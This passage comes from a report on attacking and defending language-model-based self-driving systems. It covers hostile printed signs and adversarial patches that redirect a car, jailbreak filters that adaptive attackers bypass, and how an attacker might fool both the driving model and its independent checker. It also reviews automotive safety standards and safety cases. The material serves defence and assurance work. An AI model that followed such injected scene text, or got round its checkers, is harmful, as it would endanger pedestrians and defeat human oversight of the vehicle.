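The researchers also describe a "physical-world vehicle" study, in which a person drove through a simulated scene where a pedestrian ran into the road. The researchers later gave the recorded images to the models. DriveLM failed to stop in 13 of 20 trials on its own and in 8 of 20 with GuardAD, while the human driver hit the pedestrian in 7. Even in the best case, where GuardAD fixed five failures and caused no new ones, two equally good systems would produce such an uneven split about 6% of the time. The scoring also apparently accepted a decision to stop at any time in the last 2.5 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 1.7 seconds of hard braking to stop,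 so some of those decisions could have come too late.

### A simpler controller that can overrule the model

SafeAuto and GuardAD check a high-level action, such as "stop" or "turn left". A checker also has to test the path itself, because Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, found that altered images can make Alpamayo's path unsafe while its stated reasoning stays the same. An independent checker does this with a separate and much simpler controller, which can veto the model's path and replace it. The most basic version calculates how much room the car needs to stop:

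stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds needs 7.5 m to stop. If somebody is on the crosswalk and the model's path goes through it, the checker has to start braking before the car gets that close. Engineers can prove that the checker stops the car in time at every speed, which they can't do for a network with billions of parameters. But the proof holds only if its assumptions do, including the braking rate. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 13.2 m.

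The proof also assumes that the checker has accurate positions and speeds for other road users. The checker must measure these itself, because relying on the model's description would repeat the model's mistakes. A second language model that uses the same camera is a poor substitute, because patches transferred well between models in the tests by Fernandez and colleagues. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, so words on a sign don't affect their readings. However, they can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so a checker that enforces red lights needs a camera or a signal from the light itself.

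Hidden areas need a separate rule. The checker can't detect a child behind the van, but it can limit the car's speed so the car can stop before the crosswalk. When the crosswalk is 5 m away, the limit is about 24 km/h under the dry-road assumptions.

A checker that looks only for collisions would let a car take a wrong turn that is legal and free of obstacles, and the misleading instructions in *ICR-Drive* mostly made cars get lost. Enforcing the planned route would catch the wrong turn, unless the attacker has also changed the route. The checker would also accept a needless stop, because a stationary car has a stopping distance of zero. A sign that makes the model stop on a fast road could therefore cause a crash without triggering a veto.

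If the checker always responds by braking, an attacker might be able to stop the car just by creating a false obstacle. A better fallback would choose between slowing down, continuing to a safe place and stopping in the lane, but each option makes the controller more complicated and harder to verify.

One variant in GuardAD's experiments overruled DriveLM with a conservative action, such as stopping, whenever the model broke a rule. This variant had the lowest accident rates of any version, 28.7% and 30.2% according to the two judges. But GPT-4o's score for answer quality was 38.2, compared with 42.4 with no defence and 52.2 when GuardAD prompted the model again. The variant only approximates an independent checker, because its rules partly depend on the same camera image as the model.

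### What the defences cost

| Defence | Added delay | Effect on legitimate instructions | Ordinary driving or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | "Almost no" delay, but no measurement | Not tested | Not tested |
| SafeDriveVLA | Not reported | 17% not followed, against 45% for the basic version | Driving score of 88.2, against 85.1 for SimLingo |
| SafeAuto | 0.43 s on DriveLM, 0.74 s on Dolphins | Not reported | Answer score up 1.7 points on DriveLM |
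| GuardAD | 0.41 s on DriveLM, 0.79 s on Dolphins | Not reported | Answer score up 3.0 points on DriveLM |

The figures for SafeAuto come from the GuardAD paper. SafeDriveVLA's 17% probably overstates its false alarm rate, because after one failed instruction the test counts all later manoeuvres on that route as failures. SafeDriveVLA is clearly worse than the basic version at following speed instructions, missing the requested speed by an average of 4.3 m/s (about 15 km/h), compared with 2.6 m/s.

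GuardAD's average delay probably includes some much longer delays. GuardAD adds little work unless the first answer breaks a rule, in which case GPT-4o has to write a warning and the driving model has to answer again. Dolphins takes 2.75 seconds per answer, so an average delay of 0.79 seconds leaves time for a second answer that takes as long in at most 29% of cases. Yet the accident rate for Dolphins fell by 57 percentage points, so at least 57% of its answers must have changed. Either the second answers were much faster, or the timing test used cases that needed fewer revisions.

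These models are too slow for urgent decisions. DriveLM with GuardAD took 1.77 seconds per answer on a server with data-centre processors, and a car at 50 km/h travels 25 m in that time. Alpamayo R1 is much faster, but making it write its reasoning again would still add a delay when the car has the least time to react.

None of the papers reports false alarms per hour of driving, the rate a passenger would notice. If a checker tests the path ten times a second and wrongly rejects 1 safe path in 100,000, the car will brake for no reason about once every three hours. In heavy traffic, this could cause a crash.

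### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can choose or design an attack to get around it. A test that uses only existing attacks doesn't measure how well the defence withstands such an attacker.

Research on chatbots shows that testing a defence against only one attack can be misleading. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a perplexity filter cut the success rate of one attack on a chat model from 79.3% to 0.7%. A second attack succeeded 51.7% of the time with or without the filter, and 100% of the time when it had repeated tries. Another filter stopped one attack completely, but a different attack still succeeded 63% of the time. An attacker who knows which filter is in use can pick a method that it doesn't stop.

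*AlcaTRAz* (2026) tested a rule-based defence under 23 attack conditions, and the defence lowered the median harm score in 21. A random-search attack remained dangerous, with its median score falling only from 10 to 8. The paper attributes this to the attacker being able to optimise the added text again after the defence makes small changes to the input.

The driving studies do not include this kind of test. The 100-try search in *ReasonBreak* may adapt a little if it runs through the normaliser, but it uses the same kinds of random corruption that the normaliser was built to repair. Xie and colleagues tested their system with 15 fixed instructions and did not search for new ones that would make it choose the wrong label.

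Zhang and colleagues tested GuardAD against three existing attacks, including ADvLM and CAD. When DriveLM was attacked, its accident rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 81% to 83% without a defence and 51% to 53% with GuardAD. GuardAD made the model safer overall but hardly reduced the effect of the attacks, which added 15 to 17 percentage points to the accident rate with GuardAD and 17 to 19 without it.

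The paper gives rates to two decimal places, yet in all 15 combinations of attack and defence setting, the rate under attack is exactly a whole number of percentage points above the rate without an attack. Separate measurements would almost never produce this pattern. The researchers may have measured the increases on a smaller set of cases and added them to the rates without an attack.

A proper retest would give the attacker access to the defended system and at least as many tries as in the original attack. For the normaliser, the attacker would look for commands that it wrongly changes into different ones. For SafeDriveVLA, they would vary the wording and the requested speed. For GuardAD, they would try to use a single image both to mislead the driving model and to hide a pedestrian from the separate vision software. A lidar-based checker would need physical tests with objects that create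 false readings, and the tester would have to count needless stops as well as collisions.

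## What existing safety standards ask of a language-model component

Automotive safety standards set out what a carmaker should analyse, test and document before selling a system. Each standard covers a different cause of harm, and following a single hazard through all of them shows where each one applies.

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a junction where it should go straight. Somebody has taped a printed sign to a lamp post. The reasoning module follows the words on the sign and proposes a left turn, although people are on the side road's crosswalk. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in the CHAI tests on street photographs.

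The standards are voluntary unless a regulation makes them binding, but carmakers expect their suppliers to follow the best-known one, ISO 26262 (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019, *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*).

### Faults and integrity levels: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means protection against hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers begin by listing what the car could do wrong. They rate each hazard for severity (S, up to 3), exposure (E, up to 4) and controllability (C, up to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). A lookup table turns the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. When every rating is at least 1, the table amounts to a sum:

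S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A

Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. Turning into an occupied crosswalk could kill somebody, so its severity is 3. If the car often meets occupied crosswalks, the exposure is 4. With a supervising driver who would normally brake in time, the controllability might be 2, which gives a total of 9 and ASIL C. Without a driver, the controllability is 3, which gives a total of 10 and ASIL D. The exposure rating depends on how often the car meets an occupied crosswalk, not on how often people put up hostile signs, so the level is the same whatever causes the turn.

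The developer would then have to set a safety goal, such as "the car must not turn into an occupied crosswalk", and meet it with the rigour ASIL D requires. Nobody knows how to develop a language model with billions of parameters to that level. But ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between independent parts of the system, so a simple checker that can block the turn could meet most of the requirement.

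The sign doesn't stop the camera, processor or software from working as designed. An engineer could call the turn a malfunction, since nobody wanted the car to make it, but the standard's methods for tracing causes cover defects and hardware failures, and there are none here. The draft scope in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* limits the document to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes "nominal performance", or how well a working system does its job.

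That draft belongs to the third edition of ISO 26262. The current edition was published in 2018. A 12-week ballot on the new Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026 and runs into January 2027. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would be released no earlier than 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics it needs to cover.

Controllability causes a separate problem, because the standard defines it by the driver's reactions. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose to supplement it with "transferability", the car's ability to hand control to a fallback system in time. They grade it from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no workable fallback) and compare the design with the test evidence:

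gap = class that the evidence supports − class that the design claims

If a developer claims T1 but tests under some conditions support only T3, the gap is 2. The claim is invalid for those conditions unless the developer changes the design or the car's permitted operating conditions. A fallback can fall short for ordinary reasons, such as a blocked shoulder when the car needs to pull over.

The printed sign would probably expose a large gap in the method of Shinde and colleagues, who want developers to record how long a handover takes. A handover starts when the system detects a problem. A reasoning module that follows the sign doesn't report one, so the handover never starts unless something else detects the bad turn. The method also grades fallbacks by type of fault, so a developer would have to add following hostile text to the list of faults.

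### Insufficient function and foreseeable misuse: ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers much of what ISO 26262 leaves out. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) traces these hazards to inadequate specification or inadequate performance. In the case of the sign, perhaps nobody specified which words in a street the model may follow, or perhaps somebody did and the model followed the wrong ones anyway. The standard applies to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, so it includes the assisted driving that most customers have today.

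Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They decide whether the car's response is acceptable, change the system or restrict its use if it isn't, and test again. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe how the standard sorts driving scenarios:

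| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios (Area 2) and unknown ones (Area 3). The CHAI study moved printed commands from Area 3 to Area 2 for anyone who read it, so a developer can no longer treat them as unforeseen. There will be other hazards still in Area 3. Radlak and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,470 hazards for computer vision alone, and a model that also interprets language must have more.

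ISO 21448 would require a developer to consider an advertisement whose slogan happens to read like a driving command. The standard does not apply to "cybersecurity threats", so it would not cover the same words if somebody put them up to misdirect cars. The image and the wrong turn could be identical in both cases. Which standard applies depends on the intention of the person who put up the words, which the car cannot detect.

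This division has a practical basis, because misleading words pose very different risks when they appear by accident and when someone places them deliberately. Suppose they appear by accident at one occupied crosswalk in every 100 million km, and the model follows them half the time. A fleet that drives 100,000 km a day would make about one wrong turn every five and a half years. Now suppose somebody puts the words at a junction that the fleet passes 40 times a day, with people on the crosswalk a fifth of the time. The fleet would make about four wrong turns on the first day. Analysts who base a SOTIF assessment on accidental frequency could accept the first risk without ever considering the second.

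ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger in a hurry telling the car to "keep going". It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". A passenger who falsely claims a medical emergency to make the car drive more aggressively falls somewhere between the two, because the lie is deliberate but easy to foresee.

A second edition has been a working draft since July 2026, and its scope keeps both exclusions. Even ISO 21448 does not quite fit this kind of model. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used it for their scene-by-scene noise limits, but they describe VLA planners as "not yet covered by automotive safety standards" and their own analysis as exploratory rather than a compliance procedure.

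### AI components: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the document that applies most directly to the language model. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and it adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI parts of a vehicle. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, so someone applying it to the model would take the goal about occupied crosswalks as given and work out what the model has to do to help meet it.

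For the sign, the developer might decide that words other than those on official traffic signs must never change the choice of turn. They would have to define the range of inputs over which this must hold, obtain data that covers it, test the model alone and within the larger system, and work out how far virtual tests can replace physical ones. After release, they would collect field data. The contents include a section on retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment, which matters for a product that changes every few months.

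The document does not set a pass mark. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. ISO also limits the scope to machine learning in general and leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A developer could follow the whole document and still choose how many signs to test, how many tries to allow and what breach rate to accept.

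ISO/PAS 8800 is less clear about attacks. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* says the document emphasises cybersecurity measures, but the causes of harm named in its scope are insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A sign can exploit an insufficient output, which gives the developer a reason to include hostile signs in the tests, but not a method for choosing them.

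ISO is replacing the specification with a series of full standards. On 7 October 2026, it registered projects for a first part on definitions and concepts and for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will set general requirements. Part 2's scope allows later parts to add requirements for specific AI methods, such as machine learning. Work on a separate report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June. None of the three is far enough along for developers to use.

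### Deliberate attacks: ISO/SAE 21434

The hostile sign should find its place in ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity. ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) sets requirements for managing security risks in a vehicle's electronic systems, including their components and interfaces. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. Applied to the sign, it would go roughly like this:

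1. Identify what needs protection: the choice of manoeuvre.
2. Describe the damage: the car hits somebody on the crosswalk.
3. Describe the threat: false instructions reach the model through the camera.
4. Trace the attack path: design a phrase, print it and put it where cars will see it.
5. Rate the harm and how feasible the attack is.
6. Decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk, and record why.

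The feasibility rating fits language models badly. It is often based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. CHAI's attacker needs some of each, including the developer's standing instructions to the model and a chance to practise on it. Counting all of this could make the attack look harder than it is, because one expert has to do the work only once. If the phrase then appears on the internet, anyone with a printer can use it, so the rating should reflect the least skilled person who might copy it.

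A team could also leave the sign out of its analysis. Car security has mostly meant protecting networks, wireless links and diagnostic ports, and the person with the sign uses none of them. The analysis would cover the sign only if the team counted the camera's view of the street as an interface. The standard prescribes no particular technology or solution, so it doesn't specify whether to do so.

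*AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), from the industry association GlobalPlatform, lists threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), testing methods and supply-chain management among the practices that companies need to adapt for AI. HORIBA, which sells vehicle testing services, also argues that traditional assurance methods need adapting for AI systems.

Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the standard's second edition to begin in 2026 and take more than three years, with no change in scope. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) forecast that two companion documents would arrive sooner, in early 2026. PAS 8475 covers how much rigour a component needs and how feasible an attack is, and TR 8477 covers security testing. Krzeszewski's roadmap would merge TR 8477 into the second edition.

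### The safety case: UL 4600

UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It began in 2020 as a standard for fully automated products, and its third edition dates from 2023. Radlak and colleagues explain that the standard defines the topics a safety case must address but doesn't set performance limits or recommend a technology.

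An assessor could therefore ask why the developer believes that a printed sign won't send the car into a crosswalk, and saying that the security team handles signs would not be a good answer without that team's evidence. UL 4600 is thus the hardest of the five to satisfy while ignoring the hazard. But somebody still has to raise the question, and the developer proposes what evidence is enough. Its focus on full automation also leaves out cars with a supervising driver, including those that Chinese carmakers sell with VLA systems today.

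### Between the safety team and the security team

The two kinds of analysis usually belong to different people, who use different methods. Safety engineers estimate how often conditions occur and how badly they end. Security engineers ask what somebody could do on purpose. Each team can have a respectable reason for leaving a hostile instruction to the other:

| Event | Safety analysis (ISO 21448) | Security analysis (ISO/SAE 21434) |
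|---|---|---|
| An advertisement happens to read like a command | Included as a triggering condition | Left out, because nobody is attacking |
| Somebody puts up the same words to misdirect cars | Left out as a cybersecurity threat | Included if the team counts the camera's view as an interface |
| A hurried passenger says "keep going" | Included as foreseeable misuse | Left out |
| Speech recognition turns "left" into "right" | Included as insufficient performance | Left out unless somebody caused it |
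| A passenger orders the car to drive at people | Probably left out as feature abuse | Doubtful, because the passenger is allowed to give orders |

The last row shows the widest gap. Security controls mainly keep out people without permission, but this passenger is authorised. The car recognised the voice, transcribed the words correctly and sent them to the right component. Yet someone outside the car, who hasn't agreed to any terms of use, could die.

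Splitting the work can also leave each team with only part of the evidence. The security team may find a sign that changes the model's answer without knowing whether the planner would act on it, while the safety team may know which turns are dangerous but test only text that misleads the model by accident. A simple remedy is to start with the dangerous movement and require both teams to list its causes, accidental or deliberate. The standards allow this because their exclusions limit only what each document covers.

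### The United Nations rules

Vehicle law in most large markets draws on rules from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body under the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Its cybersecurity rule, UN Regulation No. 155, has been in force since 2021. It requires a manufacturer to run an audited system for managing cyber risk, assess the risks of each vehicle type, and test its security measures before the type is approved. The rule doesn't single out learned components, so it implies adversarial testing of a language model only if the manufacturer's own risk assessment identifies an attack on the model as a risk.

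On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. It held two votes, one for each of the international agreements involved, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals. In its drafting record, UNECE (2026) numbers the version under the 1958 agreement as Regulation 185.

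These rules have been adopted, and a UNECE official told AFP he expected them to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote, but January fits better with the 1958 agreement, which normally gives countries six months to object.

The UNECE requirements follow the logic of UL 4600. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises the main duties as a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relied on the structured argument of a safety case instead of a single performance figure. Neither summary lists attacks on a learned component as a separate test, so such testing is best described as implied.

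The rules imply fairly strongly that a printed sign should not be able to misdirect the car. According to WAM, the car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and a competent driver would not turn into a crowd because of a notice on a lamp post. A manufacturer that knew its model might do so would struggle to argue that the risk was reasonable. But the rules don't cover assisted driving, where the driver is still responsible. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), also urges caution about what approval means, describing the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

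### Regional and national law

The national and EU laws below are as enacted on the dates given, and anyone relying on them should check for later amendments.

| Jurisdiction | Main legal basis | Adversarial testing of a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Type approval, including UN Regulation 155; AI Act of 2024 | Implied by type approval; named in the AI Act, but not directly binding on cars |
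| United States | Self-certification, defect recalls and crash reporting | Absent from the federal safety standards |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Absent from the Act; could be implied by its safety standard |
| China | Mandatory cybersecurity standard GB 44495-2024 | Security tests required, but none specific to learned components |

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist data poisoning and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. This requirement doesn't apply directly to self-driving cars, because the Act exempts motor vehicles, which have their own approval laws, from most of its duties. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Until a vehicle rule includes the duty to resist adversarial examples, a type-approval authority can't reject a car just for failing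 to meet it. The authority can still raise an altered road sign as a cybersecurity issue under UN Regulation 155.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a driving model before sale. The road-safety agency NHTSA can investigate a defect and seek a recall, so it might act after sale against a car that obeyed printed signs. The American vote for the UN rules doesn't change this, because the country still has to turn them into domestic regulations.

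The British Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the details of authorisation to later regulations, so any requirement for adversarial testing would have to appear there.

People's Daily Online's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China helped write the UN rules. China still needs domestic rules to apply them. Its cybersecurity standard, which has applied to new vehicle types since 2026, focuses on external connections, communications, software updates and data. A hostile sign reaches the model without interfering with any of these. In 2025, China also consulted on a mandatory standard for assisted driving, which would be the more relevant place to address signs and spoken orders for the cars that Chinese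 customers already own.

### Whether language models need requirements of their own

Radlak and colleagues argued for adapting existing standards, saying that a separate one for machine learning would take years to negotiate and might duplicate or contradict the others. Carmakers have used ISO 26262 since 2011, and a learned component has to work with ordinary software and hardware that already follow it. ISO 26262 also leaves engineers plenty of room to choose their methods. Radlak and colleagues cited an analysis that found about 70% of the standard's recommended techniques for testing small pieces of software could apply to machine learning, directly or with changes.

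The proposal starts with the whole vehicle instead of treating the model as another piece of code. This works well for the printed sign. "Don't turn into an occupied crosswalk" is a requirement for the car, and an independent checker can enforce it without interpreting the sign. The requirement would stay the same even if the model were replaced, retrained or completely fooled.

But Radlak and colleagues excluded end-to-end learning, and a VLA that turns camera images into a path is close to end-to-end. Their plan fits a language model whose suggestions pass through a conventional planner much better than it fits Alpamayo.

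Yu and colleagues argue that instructions create hazards that earlier methods for machine-learning systems don't address. They extended the ISO 26262 hazard analysis for SimLingo and made "reject dangerous instructions" one of the system's functions, alongside tasks such as reaching the destination. Obeying a dangerous instruction then counts as a malfunction, so an analysis designed for malfunctions can cover it. They also added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a reasonable instruction in each of nine situations, from crossing an intersection to reversing. A conventional hazard analysis doesn't include these, so, like the scoring in *DriveSafe*, it would favour a car that refused every instruction.

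This extends an existing method, so the two sides mostly agree on the process. They disagree over whether developers should be free to decide what to test in a language model or whether a standard should specify it.

Engineers can list the positions of a gear selector, but not everything that a passenger might say or that might be written on a sign. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ possible strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but the tests with garbled text showed that nonsense can also affect how the car moves. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for developers to define the input space, but for language they could interpret that in almost any way until a standard specifies which channels, languages and kinds of attack to include.

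Conventional software tests rarely need repetition, because the same input normally gives the same result, but a language model's output can vary randomly between runs. If the model obeys an adversarial sign in one run out of 50, a developer who tests the sign once has a 98% chance of seeing no problem. A rule requiring a minimum number of runs would be short and easy to check, and it would stop a company from passing simply by testing less.

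The case for requiring adversarial testing is strongest when a model is updated. With ordinary code, engineers can trace which functions a change affects and retest those, but retraining can alter a model's response to any input, and even a small edit to its system prompt can change how the car drives. ISO 26262 already requires change management, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers re-approval, but neither specifies how much of the adversarial testing a developer must repeat. A useful rule would require developers to rerun a fixed set of past attacks, to catch weaknesses that return, and to search for new attacks on the updated model with as much effort as before.

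Detailed requirements for language models may go out of date quickly, so they should go in a document that is easy to revise. Leaving them to each carmaker, as supporters of the existing standards might prefer, would work only if every carmaker had a good safety case. A checker that protects people in a crosswalk, for example, could still let a sign divert the car. The planned ISO 8800 series could include a short set of these requirements without replacing any existing standard, but neither of the parts registered in October is specific to language models.

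## What evidence a safety case would need

Existing standards let a developer decide how many hostile signs to test and what breach rate to accept, but the developer has to justify those decisions in the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain for as long as the system is in use, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends developing it alongside the design.

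### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car does not turn into an occupied crosswalk". Evidence is anything that establishes a relevant fact, such as the results of a track test. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A side claim adds an assumption or a further reason, for example that the crosswalks on the track resemble those in the city.

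A defeater is a doubt or objection that weakens any of these. In an example from *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a video of the car following a printed sign into the crosswalk. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that doesn't show it is false. For example, if nobody checked the automated judge's breach counts against human labels, the breach rate doesn't support the claim that the car is safe, though the car may still be safe.

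Developers tend to look for evidence that their product works, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends actively searching for defeaters and recording them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) requires the team to either refute a defeater or accept it and change the argument or the system. Until then, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. One unchecked judge could therefore leave the claim that the whole car is safe unsupported. This rule is strict, but it prevents a developer from recording a serious doubt and proceeding without resolving it.

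### Patterns for spoken and written instructions

A safety-case pattern is a template with blanks for the details of a particular system. RAISE, the method Yu and colleagues propose for driving VLAs, includes one pattern for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts adequate ones. Both divide the claim by what the car is doing, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing, because the same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Developers keep dividing until they reach claims that evidence can support directly.

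A tester can't test the claim "the car handles language safely", but can check whether the car refuses to reverse when somebody is behind it. If no test result supports this narrower claim, the gap is visible in the diagram. Using both patterns also prevents a developer from making a successful case for a car that refuses everything.

Yu and colleagues applied the patterns to SimLingo. Their top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, is meant to hold under listed conditions, one of which is that the other vehicles and pedestrians in the simulator behave randomly. That may be a fair assumption for ordinary traffic, but not for an attacker who tapes a sign to a van. The published branches of the argument that deal with instructions are incomplete, and they cover what users tell the car rather than words in the scene. The example shows how to organise the argument but does not establish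 that SimLingo is safe.

SimLingo's own test results could support some of the claims. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the model on 220 simulated routes of about 150 metres each. The model completed 67% of them without an infraction and had an average driving score of 85 out of 100. The other routes, about 72 of them, must therefore have averaged about 54 points. Under the scoring formula, a completed route with one collision scores 50 if the car hits a pedestrian and 60 if it hits a vehicle. An average score of 85 is therefore compatible with a collision on nearly a third of these short routes.

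The evidence on instructions is less direct. SimLingo's prompt contains a flag that sets whether the model should follow unsafe instructions. When the flag is on, the model should plan whatever it is told, even driving into an object, so that researchers can check its understanding without carrying out the plan. It succeeded in 73% of these open-loop tests, which measure how well it follows instructions, including dangerous ones. Renz and colleagues also trained the model to reject unsafe instructions when the flag is off. A safety case would need that rejection rate, which isn't among the paper's main results.

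The later SafeDriveVLA tests provide some of the missing evidence, and it is unfavourable. SimLingo had at least 60 collisions over 150 routes with unsafe instructions, though some of these were probably ordinary driving errors. The result still casts doubt on the claim that SimLingo can reject dangerous instructions, and the claim would remain unsupported until someone separated the collisions caused by the instructions from those caused by ordinary errors.

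Yu and colleagues assume that SimLingo is in "action mode", which probably means that the flag is off. If a passenger's words enter the same prompt as the flag, a tester should check whether the passenger could switch it on by speaking.

### A branch for hostile text in the scene

The same approach can be extended to the printed sign. Suppose a developer plans a driverless taxi service on city streets with speeds of up to 50 km/h, and claims that hostile text in the scene does not cause unacceptable risk there. The argument could divide that claim like this:

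| Supporting claim | Evidence | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows which attackers to expect | Threat analysis stating their access, skill and search effort | Somebody publishes a working phrase that anyone can print |
| The tests cover the scenes and texts that matter | A grid of scenes and attack types, with a reason for every gap | The service expands to a district with signs in another language |
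| Hostile text rarely causes a dangerous plan | Closed-loop breach rates with intervals and clean control runs | The testers had fewer tries than the expected attacker |
| The simulated results hold on real roads | Trials of printed signs with the actual car at normal speeds | Letters are easier to read through the real camera |
| The rest of the car corrects dangerous plans | Tests of the checker and the fallback | The same sign also misleads the checker |
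| The developer will notice if the risk rises | Records of overruled plans and reviews of incidents | The cars delete the images that would show the sign |

The developer would also need a matching claim that the car still obeys legitimate text, such as a temporary sign at roadworks.

The number of runs needed to cover all test conditions grows quickly. Nine driving situations, five types of attack, four languages and three lighting conditions give 540 combinations. If each needs 300 runs to support a breach rate below 1%, the total is 162,000 runs, which may be feasible in a simulator but not on a track. Testers could instead start with about 45 combinations, chosen so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once, and then use the remaining runs where the model did worst.

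Physical trials are too slow to produce large samples, so their main use is to check the simulator. The developer could test 30 signs both in the simulator and on the track, then compare the results sign by sign. Similar overall breach rates would not be enough, because different signs could be causing the breaches in each setting. If the simulator can't predict which signs cause breaches on the track, its 162,000 runs are much weaker evidence of what would happen on the street.

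Testers can test the fallback without waiting for the model to fail by feeding dangerous paths directly into the rest of the car and recording whether it rejects them in time. They also need some runs with the sign in view, because injected paths can't show whether the sign also affects the checker.

### From a breach rate to a crash risk

A breach of the model is only one step towards an injury. For hostile signs, the expected harm is roughly

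serious injuries per year = encounters with hostile signs × chance of a breach × chance that the rest of the car fails to correct it × chance that an uncorrected breach seriously injures somebody

Each factor depends on the one before it, so the third applies only after a breach has occurred. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Factor | Central figure | Possible range | Injuries per year across that range |
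|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year | 1,000 | 10 to 100,000 | 0.001 to 10 |
| Chance of a breach | 20% | 10% to 40% | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Chance of no correction | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.01 to 1 |
| Chance of a serious injury | 5% | 2% to 10% | 0.04 to 0.2 |

The central figures give 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1 serious injuries a year, or one every ten years. The number of encounters adds the most uncertainty to this estimate because it could vary by a factor of 10,000. It depends on how many people decide to put up signs, which a developer can't measure before the service starts.

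Of the factors the developer can influence, correction matters most in this example. Halving the breach rate prevents half of the injuries, while cutting the checker's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents 90% of them. Most attack studies measure the breach rate, one of the two factors with the least effect on this result.

Older research on stop signs shows how much the rest of the driving system can affect whether an attack works. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested attacks designed to hide a stop sign from the detection software. The most effective one succeeded more than 70% of the time against the detector alone, but none of the attacks made the complete driving system run a stop sign at normal speeds for those roads.

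Repeated detection can protect a car from an attack that hides a stop sign in most frames. If the attack hides the sign in 70% of frames, independently each time, the chance that it hides the sign in 20 frames in a row is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. A car whose software stores a sign after detecting it once would nearly always stop. Successful attacks on language models may be harder to filter out this way, because the patches beside a simulated road usually kept working for several frames in a row.

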